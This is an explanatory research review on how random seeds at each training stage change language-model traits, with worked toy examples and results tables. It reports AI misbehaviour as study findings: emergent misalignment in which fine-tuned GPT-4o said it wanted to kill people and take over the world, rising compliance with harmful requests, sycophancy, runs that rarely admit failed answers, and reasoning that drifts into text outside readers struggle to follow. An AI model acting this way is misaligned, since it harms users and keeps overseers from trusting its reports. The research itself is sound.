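
To test whether training removes the bias, Li and colleagues examined the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its prediction. They gave the same random inputs to a trained and an untrained model and selected the entries whose average was unusually high in both. They then correlated the two models' values for each of these entries across inputs and checked whether the correlations were higher than chance.

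They did this with four seeds, after training on about 10 billion tokens. Every trained model matched its own starting point, with p-values of 0.003 or less. When they paired trained models with the starting points of other seeds, no p-value fell below 0.035, so none met their threshold of 0.01. Training all four models on the same data in the same order had not erased the differences between seeds. The correlations were weak, and Li and colleagues needed many random inputs to detect them.

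A model's weights also contain evidence of its random starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting points by comparing their weights and internal activity. The test identified every pair with a shared origin among the 210 pairs of 21 public models. It still worked when one model had been fine-tuned for a long time.

A network can keep such clear traces of its seed while its output barely shows them, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. If two units in a hidden layer swap places and take their connections with them, every output stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1) equivalent arrangements. The seed determines which one the network gets, and nothing in the training objective pushes it towards another.

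The simplest example has only two weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, analyse a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose the correct output equals the input, so training has to bring ab to 1. With the loss (ab − 1)² and very small training steps, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a

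The rate of change of a² − b² is 2a·da/dt − 2b·db/dt. Substituting the two rates gives −4(ab − 1)ab + 4(ab − 1)ab, which is zero. So a² − b² keeps its starting value however long training lasts:

| Run | Start (a, b) | a² − b² throughout | End (a, b) | ab at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | (1.27, 0.79) | 1 |

The trained models give the same output for every input, but anyone who can see the weights can tell which run each came from.

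Another explanation for the signature that Li and colleagues found is that training corrects a model's predictions on ordinary text, and so affects the hidden state only as far as those predictions require. This leaves behaviour on random strings underspecified, so a trace of the seed can survive there and might also affect behaviour on other unfamiliar prompts. But random strings are far less like ordinary text than personality items are, so the signature alone is weak evidence that the seed affects a personality profile.

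### How quickly the starting point stops mattering

Real training differs from the two-weight example in ways that can erase such traces. Das and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They multiplied the random initial weights by different factors, trained the networks, and measured how much the final accuracy depended on the factor, averaging the results over ten seeds.

With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version had learned its training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, and two related methods cut the range from 26.5 percentage points to between 4 and 5.

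Plain gradient descent could also lose its dependence on the starting scale. In one experiment, a higher learning rate combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, reduced the range to 0.3 points. Das and colleagues conclude that the number of passes is the wrong measure of time. They propose a different clock for each way of erasing the starting point:

| What erases the starting point | Clock |
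|---|---|
| Noise in plain gradient descent | (1/b) · Σ η² |
| Weight decay | λ · Σ η |
| Adam and related methods | Σ η |

Here η is the learning rate at each step, b is the number of examples per step (not the weight b above), λ is the strength of the weight decay, and Σ sums over all steps. A low learning rate makes η² tiny, so thousands of extra passes barely advance the first clock. In two experiments with weight decay, the range was still 17.4 points at a weight-decay clock reading of 0.94, but below 1 point at 4.7. Similarly, in the two-weight example, weight decay multiplies a² − b² by e to the power of minus twice the clock reading, which leaves 15% of it at 0.94 and under 0.01% at 4.7.

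Language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, often with weight decay, so these results suggest that they too lose much of their dependence on the starting point. If weight decay acts directly on the weights, the settings published by Suzuki and colleagues imply that it would leave roughly half of each initial weight, or slightly more, after 100 billion tokens, and about 0.2% after ten times as many steps. This estimate ignores everything else that training does to the weights, but it is consistent with the fading fingerprints.

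Das and colleagues changed the scale of the initial weights, not the seed, which limits the comparison. Two runs that differ only in their seed would share the same scale. A network could stop depending on that scale and still keep the direction set by its initial random numbers, which Li and colleagues detected. Das and colleagues list language models among the cases they still want to study.

### From predictions to traits

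These studies compared next-token probabilities, test answers, generated text, weights or internal activity, but none measured personality. *PolyPythias* came a little closer with tests of gender bias, where scores varied widely between seeds. The researchers think this variation reflects small, poor-quality tests more than real differences in bias. That may be right, but confirming it would require repeating the measurement with other test items.

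Evidence from other behaviour suggests that the pretraining seed can still matter after post-training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the DataDecide models the same safety training. The models' patterns of refusal correlated at 0.98 within a pretraining run, 0.81 across pretraining seeds and 0.78 across data recipes.

Even if we knew precisely how closely two models' next-token predictions agree, we could not tell how far their profiles differ. Suppose that A answers an extraversion item with 4 seventy per cent of the time and with 3 otherwise, while B does the reverse. Their average answers are 3.7 and 3.3, and the KL divergence is 0.34, the same as in the "kind" and "shy" example. If A leans towards extraversion in this way on all ten items of a scale, the trait scores differ by 0.4. If A leans that way on five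 items and B on the other five, the trait scores are equal. The average divergence is 0.34 in both cases because it does not take into account which model leans towards extraversion on each item.

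## What a new seed changes in supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining leaves A and B with slightly different habits, and supervised fine-tuning then trains both on the same example answers. This may erase the differences they inherited. But fine-tuning also has a seed of its own, which may add new ones. We can split a fine-tuned model's true score on a trait into three parts:

θ = μ + p + f

Here μ is the recipe's average, p is what remains of the pretraining seed's effect, and f is the effect of the fine-tuning seed. Because f averages zero for each pretrained model, the run variance is the variance of p plus the variance of f. Researchers who fine-tune one pretrained model many times hold p constant, so they measure only the variance of f and will underestimate the run variance if pretraining differences remain after fine-tuning.

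Chang and colleagues cite studies in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because some computations do not give exactly the same result each time.

### Cognitive biases and cross-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They scored each model on 32 biases, and these scores form a profile much like a personality profile.

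Most of the scores come from comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of the testing equipment a manager should allocate to a new procedure. The other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model shows anchoring if this irrelevant number raises its answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias.

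The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, a design they call cross-tuning. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced 12 models. To save computing power, they trained adapters and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

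The fine-tuning seed had a clear effect on the profiles. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 depending on the combination. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by at most 0.02 between seeds. The seed affected some biases much more than others. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.11 on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, the same models scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

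Here are the results for four biases, as the mean over three seeds with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.11) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.11 (0.18) |
| Belief bias | −0.20 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.14) | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 (0.10) | −0.09 (0.07) | 0.17 (0.14) | −0.02 (0.03) |
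| Status-quo bias | −0.23 (0.44) | 0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.29) |

The framing effect (changing one's answer when the same facts are worded differently) and belief bias depend mostly on the pretrained model. Loss aversion depends mostly on the fine-tuning data. Status-quo bias varies too much between seeds to show any pattern.

To compare whole profiles, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model as a point in a space with one dimension per bias and checked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by dataset. Models built on the same pretrained model were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for models built on different ones. The difference was smaller when they grouped models by dataset (1.24 against 1.28). The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.104 for pretrained models and 0.028 for datasets.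 The researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining and that the seed adds mild fluctuations.

The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The clustering compares the effect of the pretrained model with that of the dataset, but it doesn't compare either with the effect of the seed. By a rough calculation from the published scores for the 12 models on all 32 biases, the seed accounts for about 56% of the variance, the pretrained model for 20%, the dataset for 13%, and the combination of model and dataset for 11%. If we treat the four model-dataset combinations as recipes, the ratio of run variance to total variance is about 0.7. Measurement error inflates this figure somewhat, although most biases have 1,000 test cases. Five volatile biases contribute about 60% of the seed's share, so the typical bias varies less between seeds than the total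 suggests.

Itzhak and colleagues assume that the seed affects how a bias shows up in a model's answers but not the underlying bias itself. They could not test this because they measured only answers. They found that averaging over seeds helps recover a stable pattern. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions, which were trained without adapters, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

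The pretraining result also has limited bearing on A and B. OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining data, architecture and size, so the gap between them is recipe variance. The researchers found the same grouping among six public models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, but Llama 2 and Mistral also have different recipes. To test whether the effect of a pretraining seed survives fine-tuning, researchers need to start from pretrained models that share a recipe but differ in seed.

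### Differences inherited from the pretraining seed

Suzuki and colleagues ran such an experiment on writing style. They fine-tuned their one-billion-parameter models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and trained classifiers to tell the resulting models apart. In one test, three models started from the same pretrained weights but were fine-tuned on Alpaca in different orders. In the other, three models started from weights pretrained with different seeds and were fine-tuned on Alpaca in the same order.

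| What differed | Chance | Token counts | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the fine-tuning data | 33.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Pretrained weights | 33.3% | 38.4% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning therefore did not erase the inherited differences, and a single pass through Alpaca in a new order created differences that were about as easy to detect. It is less clear whether fine-tuning weakened the inherited differences. Before fine-tuning, the neural classifier did about as well as it did afterward on models that differed only in their initial weights, and better on models whose data order differed too. The paper does not specify which kind of pretrained model it used for the fine-tuning test.

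*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) separates the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds more directly. The researchers fine-tuned models from 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, using ten fine-tuning seeds for each, and measured how well the results generalised. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. In a smaller experiment with seven pretraining seeds and 14 fine-tuning seeds, it accounted for 89.9%, probably in part because the seven included both very good and very bad seeds.

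The researchers also tried to find out what makes a pretraining seed good. They paired the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed, then pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's original result did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order would do in the new combinations. The outcome seems to depend on the combination, so a developer could not simply reuse initial weights that had worked well before.

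By contrast, Chang and colleagues cite research on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' answers more than a new pretraining seed did. Neither result concerns personality, so we can't tell which seed would matter more for A and B. So a study that varied only the fine-tuning seed could miss most of the run variance or very little of it.

### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

How readily a model helps with dangerous requests is closer to character than its accuracy on a test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this varies between seeds. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and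 tested the model after each of five passes through the data.

The test had 440 unsafe requests, covering subjects from hate speech to financial crime. A model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every combination, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The seed affected how far it rose. The spread was widest among Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82.

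Some of this gap may come from random sampling of the answers, since Fraser and colleagues also tested one model five times and got different scores each time. But if sampling were the only cause, five scores near 0.8 on a test of 440 requests would typically span less than 0.05. The five models also differed when the researchers took each model's most likely answer instead of sampling, so training must have caused part of the variation. However, this gap was the widest among many comparisons, and the typical effect of the seed is smaller.

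The content of the data had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own answers, fine-tuning raised harmfulness far less. The rise therefore came mainly from learning unfamiliar answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes causes bad behaviour across many unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. If such a broad change in character depends on the seed, smaller changes in personality might too.

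Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, using two seeds for each open model. They fine-tuned every model separately on insecure code and on secure code. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model rated the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The effect is the average rating after secure code minus the average after insecure code.

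Only five of the 12 open models showed a statistically significant effect with either seed. An asterisk marks the significant results:

| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the last three models as inconsistent, because the effect was significant with only one seed. This description overstates the seed's influence, since Llama's 0.99 did not count as an effect while Qwen3-235B's nearly equal 1.02 did. The effect sizes are more informative. Changing the seed moved the effect by between 0.19 and 1.36 points, while the five models' average effects ranged from 0.67 to 3.74, so the seed mattered, but less than the choice of model.

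Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seed's effect in each model were independent of its effect in the others, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only one time in 16. The same seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, and that order may have led to more misalignment, but with only two seeds this is a guess.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B remained without significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with seed 100, but only up to step 12 with seed 200. A developer who stopped training between those steps could get an aligned model from one run and a misaligned one from the other, even though both would have become misaligned by the end.

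*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to push training towards different solutions, but found no run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned. This is weak evidence against several attractors, though changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

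### Which behaviours a seed moves

Sensitivity to the seed depends heavily on the task and the training method. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. By contrast, three adapters in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions. With a different training method in the same paper, scores ranged from 66.5% to 69.9% across four seeds.

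Like pretrained models, fine-tuned adapters can behave alike despite very different weights. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), researchers trained adapters with 15 seeds to predict brain activity. An adapter changes a layer's weights by the product of two smaller matrices:

ΔW = BA

The adapter matrix A starts at random values and hardly changes during training, so the weight changes from two seeds point in almost unrelated directions whatever the adapters learn. Their average similarity was 0.026, where 1 would mean the same direction, but their effects on the model's predictions correlated at 0.93.

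The most useful comparison comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, because it measured several kinds of behaviour in the same runs. The researchers trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek, using three seeds:

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Score on logic questions | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
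| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One of the three runs lost almost eight points of accuracy and often failed to give its answer in the requested form. All three reasoned in Greek and used between 132 and 152 words to do so. The researchers concluded that the language and length of the reasoning are stable across seeds, but accuracy is not.

This is true only relative to the effects of the recipe. As a percentage of the average, length varied slightly more between seeds than accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 7% against 6%. But fine-tuning had cut the typical length from about 1,000 words to about 150, so a 20-word difference between seeds is small by comparison. Accuracy, by contrast, changed more with the seed than with any recipe change the researchers tried. The Greek share had also reached its maximum, so it could not vary upwards.

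The logic questions had three possible answers: true, false and unknown. In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two kinds did not change. The researchers think the score fell because the seed changed the model's response bias, making it answer "unknown" where it used to answer "true", and not because the model got worse at logic. A seed could affect a personality questionnaire in the same way, by making a model choose the middle of the scale more often.

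When the training data push a model in a clear direction, new seeds mostly change how far it moves. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2 to strengthen or weaken its preference for phrases like "gave the book to her" over "gave her the book". Across five seeds, the preference rose by 0.66 to 0.84 in one condition and fell by 0.38 to 0.49 in another. The same seed produced both the largest rise and the largest fall. In the harmfulness results, every combination also became more harmful, but by different amounts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used three seeds for each dataset, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on bad advice but not after training on good advice.

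A change in one situation may also carry over to others in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates on the old and new subjects followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that is sycophantic in 50% of its answers about law would be sycophantic in about 31% of its answers about finance, and a model at 84% would be at about 62%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues did not vary the seed. If changing the seed has the same effect, a seed that makes an assistant more sycophantic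 on one subject will make it more sycophantic on others too, and the difference will look like a trait.

If runs differ most on traits that training leaves underspecified, changing the fine-tuning seed should affect extraversion more than agreeableness, because nearly all the example answers used to train assistants are agreeable.

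## How far repeated reinforcement learning runs differ

In reinforcement learning, each run learns from answers it generates itself, so two runs soon train on different text, whereas in supervised fine-tuning every run imitates the same example answers. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) put one small model through the same reinforcement learning 20 times. The resulting models were similarly good at arithmetic puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them, but one model admitted 26% of its failures and another admitted 90%.

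### How luck separates two runs

At each step, GRPO makes sampled answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model then samples from the updated probabilities at the next step, so a style that has just scored well appears more often.

Suppose a model can answer in a warm or a dry style, and both are equally good. It starts at 50% warm and writes two answers per step. The rewards are noisy, so luck decides which answer wins. If both answers have the same style, the update pushes that style up and down by equal amounts, and nothing changes. If the styles differ, the update multiplies the odds of the winning style by a fixed factor, say 2. Here are the first five mixed pairs in two runs:

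| Mixed pair | Winner in A | Warm share in A | Winner in B | Warm share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50% | | 50% |
| 1 | warm | 67% | dry | 33% |
| 2 | warm | 80% | dry | 20% |
| 3 | dry | 67% | warm | 33% |
| 4 | warm | 80% | dry | 20% |
| 5 | warm | 89% | dry | 11% |

A and B now have opposite styles, although neither style was better. After five mixed pairs, chance alone would put about 38% of runs at least this far from 50%.

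It also becomes harder to undo. Half of all pairs are mixed when the warm share is 50%, but only one in five are at 89% and one in 17 at 97%. The leading style has no advantage within a mixed pair, so A isn't pushed further towards warmth, but it changes more slowly because it rarely writes the dry answers that could win. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports an extreme form of this problem. When all the sampled answers contained the same wrong action, GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from, and the error remained.

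Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the objective as

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL is the divergence between their answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy case, every mix of warm and dry answers earns the same average reward, so adding the penalty makes the starting mix the single best one.

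Let n be the number of warm wins minus dry wins, so that the odds of a warm answer are 2ⁿ. Suppose the penalty halves n before each new win counts. With the same sequence of wins as before, A's n goes 1, 1.5, −0.25, 0.88, 1.44, so A ends at 73% warm and B at 27%. The gap is 46 percentage points, compared with 78 without the penalty. Longer training makes the penalty matter more. After 25 mixed pairs, a typical run is at about 97% or 3% without the penalty and about 69% or 31% with it. This is the earlier attractor equation with k = 0.5 and the starting model as the attractor. A real penalty varies in strength, but it would also hold the model back if warm answers really were better.

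Noise does not necessarily make runs differ more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that random rewards make a model's most likely answers even more likely when the prompts are narrow, but spread probability more evenly across answers when the prompts are broad. If that spreading happened in every run, the runs would become more alike.

### Admitting failure

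Feng and colleagues used puzzles from Countdown, a task in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions and applying no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The disclosure rate is the share of finished but failed attempts in which the model acknowledged its failure.

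They repeated the experiment with other models, another task (finding the shortest path through a grid) and another training algorithm, PPO. The last column divides the standard deviation of the disclosure rate across runs by that of the success rate:

| Setting | Runs | Disclosure rate | Success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% | 3.9 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% | 7.5 |
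| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% | 7.9 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown with PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% | 3.6 |

The 32B model was instructed in its prompt to report failures, with no fine-tuning on failure reports, so the instability does not depend on earlier training in the habit. The choice of test problems does not explain it either. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 20 problems on which the starting model failed and said so, but the rates on 80 other problems still ranged from 12% to 88%.

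PPO gave a much narrower range across runs, though its models also solved fewer puzzles. Small experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread either, but with only three runs each, they could easily have missed it.

In the main experiment, the standard deviation between runs grew from 6 percentage points at step 15 to 14 at step 150 and 19 at step 300. The average rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting rate and half below. We would expect an unconstrained trait to show this growing spread around a steady average.

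However, the order of the runs at step 150 hardly predicted their order at step 300 (rank correlation 0.14), so the runs were still changing places late in training. If each run had kept its position at step 150 and added new random steps from there, this growth in the spread would imply a correlation of about 0.75.

Feng and colleagues confirmed this by saving the complete state of a run at step 150 and continuing it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, half of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 points.

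Training runs with the same seed can also produce different models. In another test, the researchers kept the seed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 answers for processing. This affects the result only because computers round their calculations, and the order of the calculations changes the rounding. Six ways of dividing the batch gave disclosure rates from 19% to 85%. Repeating one of them exactly gave an identical model all five times. A company that retrained an assistant with its old seed on new hardware could therefore get a different character.

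### Thanks for the question

In one control experiment, which is close to the toy case, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to begin about half its answers with "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to determine which half. The reward did not depend on the phrase. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers with the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across the 20 runs.

The researchers then tied the same phrase to a marker in the prompt, training the model to use it after marker A and omit it after marker B. This time 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. The phrase and the reward were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from how firmly the fine-tuning had established when to use the phrase. This result matters more for our question than the one on disclosure, because a habit of thanking people is closer to personality.

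### What anchoring changed and cost

Feng and colleagues also tested a penalty like the one in the toy case, which they call reference anchoring. They applied it only to answers that were wrong but in the correct format. In the main setting, it cut the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 19 points to 9 and lowered the success rate by about 6 points. Part of the narrowing came from slower learning, since the runs without anchoring had a standard deviation of 14 points when they reached the same average success. Anchoring still reduced the spread from 14 points to 9 at that level of success.

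On the shortest-path task, anchoring removed about 70% of the spread but lowered success by 8 points. With the 7B model, it cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 9, and success rose by 7 points. Anchoring therefore doesn't always lower success, but one model on one task is too little evidence to conclude that the drop disappears with size.

Anchoring only the end of an answer, where the admission would appear, did not produce the benefit. Anchoring the failed reasoning did, but the model also learns the task from that part. If anchoring has the same effect on personality, assistants trained from one fine-tuned model would keep much of that model's profile, including any quirks that came from its seeds.

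### Private language and an effect that changed sign

A reward that checks only the final answer also doesn't constrain how a model words its reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested whether each run develops its own way of writing. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, each with five seeds for reinforcement learning and five for supervised fine-tuning, for a total of 30 runs. They then showed each trained model part of the reasoning of a sibling (a model that differed only in its seed) and had it guess the sibling's final answer without seeing the question. They also gave the reasoning to three outside models.

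The table gives the legibility of the reasoning after reinforcement learning minus its legibility after fine-tuning. A negative number means that reinforcement learning made it harder to follow:

| Reader | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Siblings | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Llama and Gemma siblings understood each other less well after reinforcement learning, while Qwen siblings understood each other better. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that these differed from run to run.

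The results don't establish that every run has a private language. Outside models also found the Llama and Gemma reasoning harder to follow, so it may just have become less clear. Comprehension fell less for siblings than for outside models, which would make sense if siblings had drifted partly in the same direction. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of reader differ in skill.

Mendi and Bent found a difference between runs that could easily have misled them. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To measure how much the decision depended on the model's written reasoning, they counted how often it changed when they replaced the reasoning with filler text, and how often it changed when they kept only the first half. The dependence gap is the first rate minus the second, so a positive gap means the content of the reasoning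 helped preserve the decision.

Three runs with the same reward but different seeds gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own. A researcher with only the second run would have concluded, with p = 0.0015, that this reward produces a negative gap. The test was valid for that one model, but testing one model on many items doesn't establish how another run would turn out. Three runs with a different reward gave gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average gaps for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, much less than the 0.18 range across the three runs with the first reward.

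### Cooperation and defection

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied a behaviour that resembles agreeableness. In one of its games, two models exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. The players swap roles at random between rounds. Each player averages 50 points a round if both always leave the coins to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both always claim everything.

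The researchers trained a Qwen model with three methods, using eight seeds for each:

| Method | Average score against itself | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each model maximises its own score | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Each model maximises the joint score | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 8.5 |

With the first two rewards, nearly all the variation came from the recipe rather than the seed. In every run, one reward produced greedy models and the other produced cooperative ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce very similar models across runs when the reward clearly favours one behaviour.

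Advantage Alignment adds a term to the update that takes account of how the other player is doing. It is meant to produce models that cooperate with cooperative players and punish greedy ones. Six of the eight seeds led to cooperation and two to defection. Piche and colleagues report that in the failed runs, the probabilities the software recorded when it generated answers stopped matching those it used in training, which led to bad updates and malformed text. The two defecting runs may therefore have broken down instead of reaching a second stable solution.

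### The reward model as a source of variation

When the reward depends on people's comparisons between answers, developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training the reward model also involves random seeds. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy with five more, which gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. The reward models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

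The reward models disagreed much more about new answers. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time on the summarising and assistant tasks. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased their disagreement, especially when the penalty was weak, because the language model moved towards answers that that reward model overrated.

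Unlike the noise in the toy case, this kind of luck does not average out. Suppose the reward model in run A scores warm answers higher than dry ones by Δ. With the penalty, the objective is highest when the odds of a warm answer equal the starting odds times e^(Δ/λ). With Δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, a model that started at 50% warm answers should end at 88%. If run B's reward model scores dry answers higher by the same Δ, B should end at 12%. Raising λ to 0.4 changes these shares to 62% and 38%.

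Later studies suggest that the problem remains, though they don't repeat the comparison of seeds at both stages. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way and got widely different scores for one answer. That example alone is weak evidence because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. They also trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with an ordinary penalty and 80 with one that is stronger where the reward models disagree. The variance of the final reward was 0.076 in the first group and 0.012 in the second, with a similar average. Part of this difference may be due to the second group's penalty being stronger overall.

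Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as ambition and competence, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, which covers warmth and connection. The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical. But Llama and Gemma have different recipes, so the result doesn't show how far two seeds of one recipe would differ.

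How much A and B differ depends largely on whether the laboratory trains a new reward model for each run. If both runs use the same one, its quirks push A and B in the same direction.

### Is reinforcement learning where personality varies?

These results make Roon's claim credible for habits that the reward ignores. To show that reinforcement learning is the main source of differences in personality, however, we would have to compare it with the earlier stages. If g is the effect of the reinforcement learning seed, a model's true score becomes

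θ = μ + p + f + g

Feng and colleagues started each set of runs from a single fine-tuned model, so they measured only the variation caused by the reinforcement learning seed, g. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, p and f, might affect the same habit just as much. No study has measured the effects of all three seeds on one trait.

How far the runs differ probably also depends on what the reward covers. Personality should drift most when a company trains a model on mathematics or code, where a program checks the answer and tone doesn't affect the reward. Feng and colleagues note that several modern recipes for such training also leave out the penalty. When raters score conversations, tone does affect the reward, which limits how far friendly traits can drift. Character training after the other stages might make the runs more similar again.

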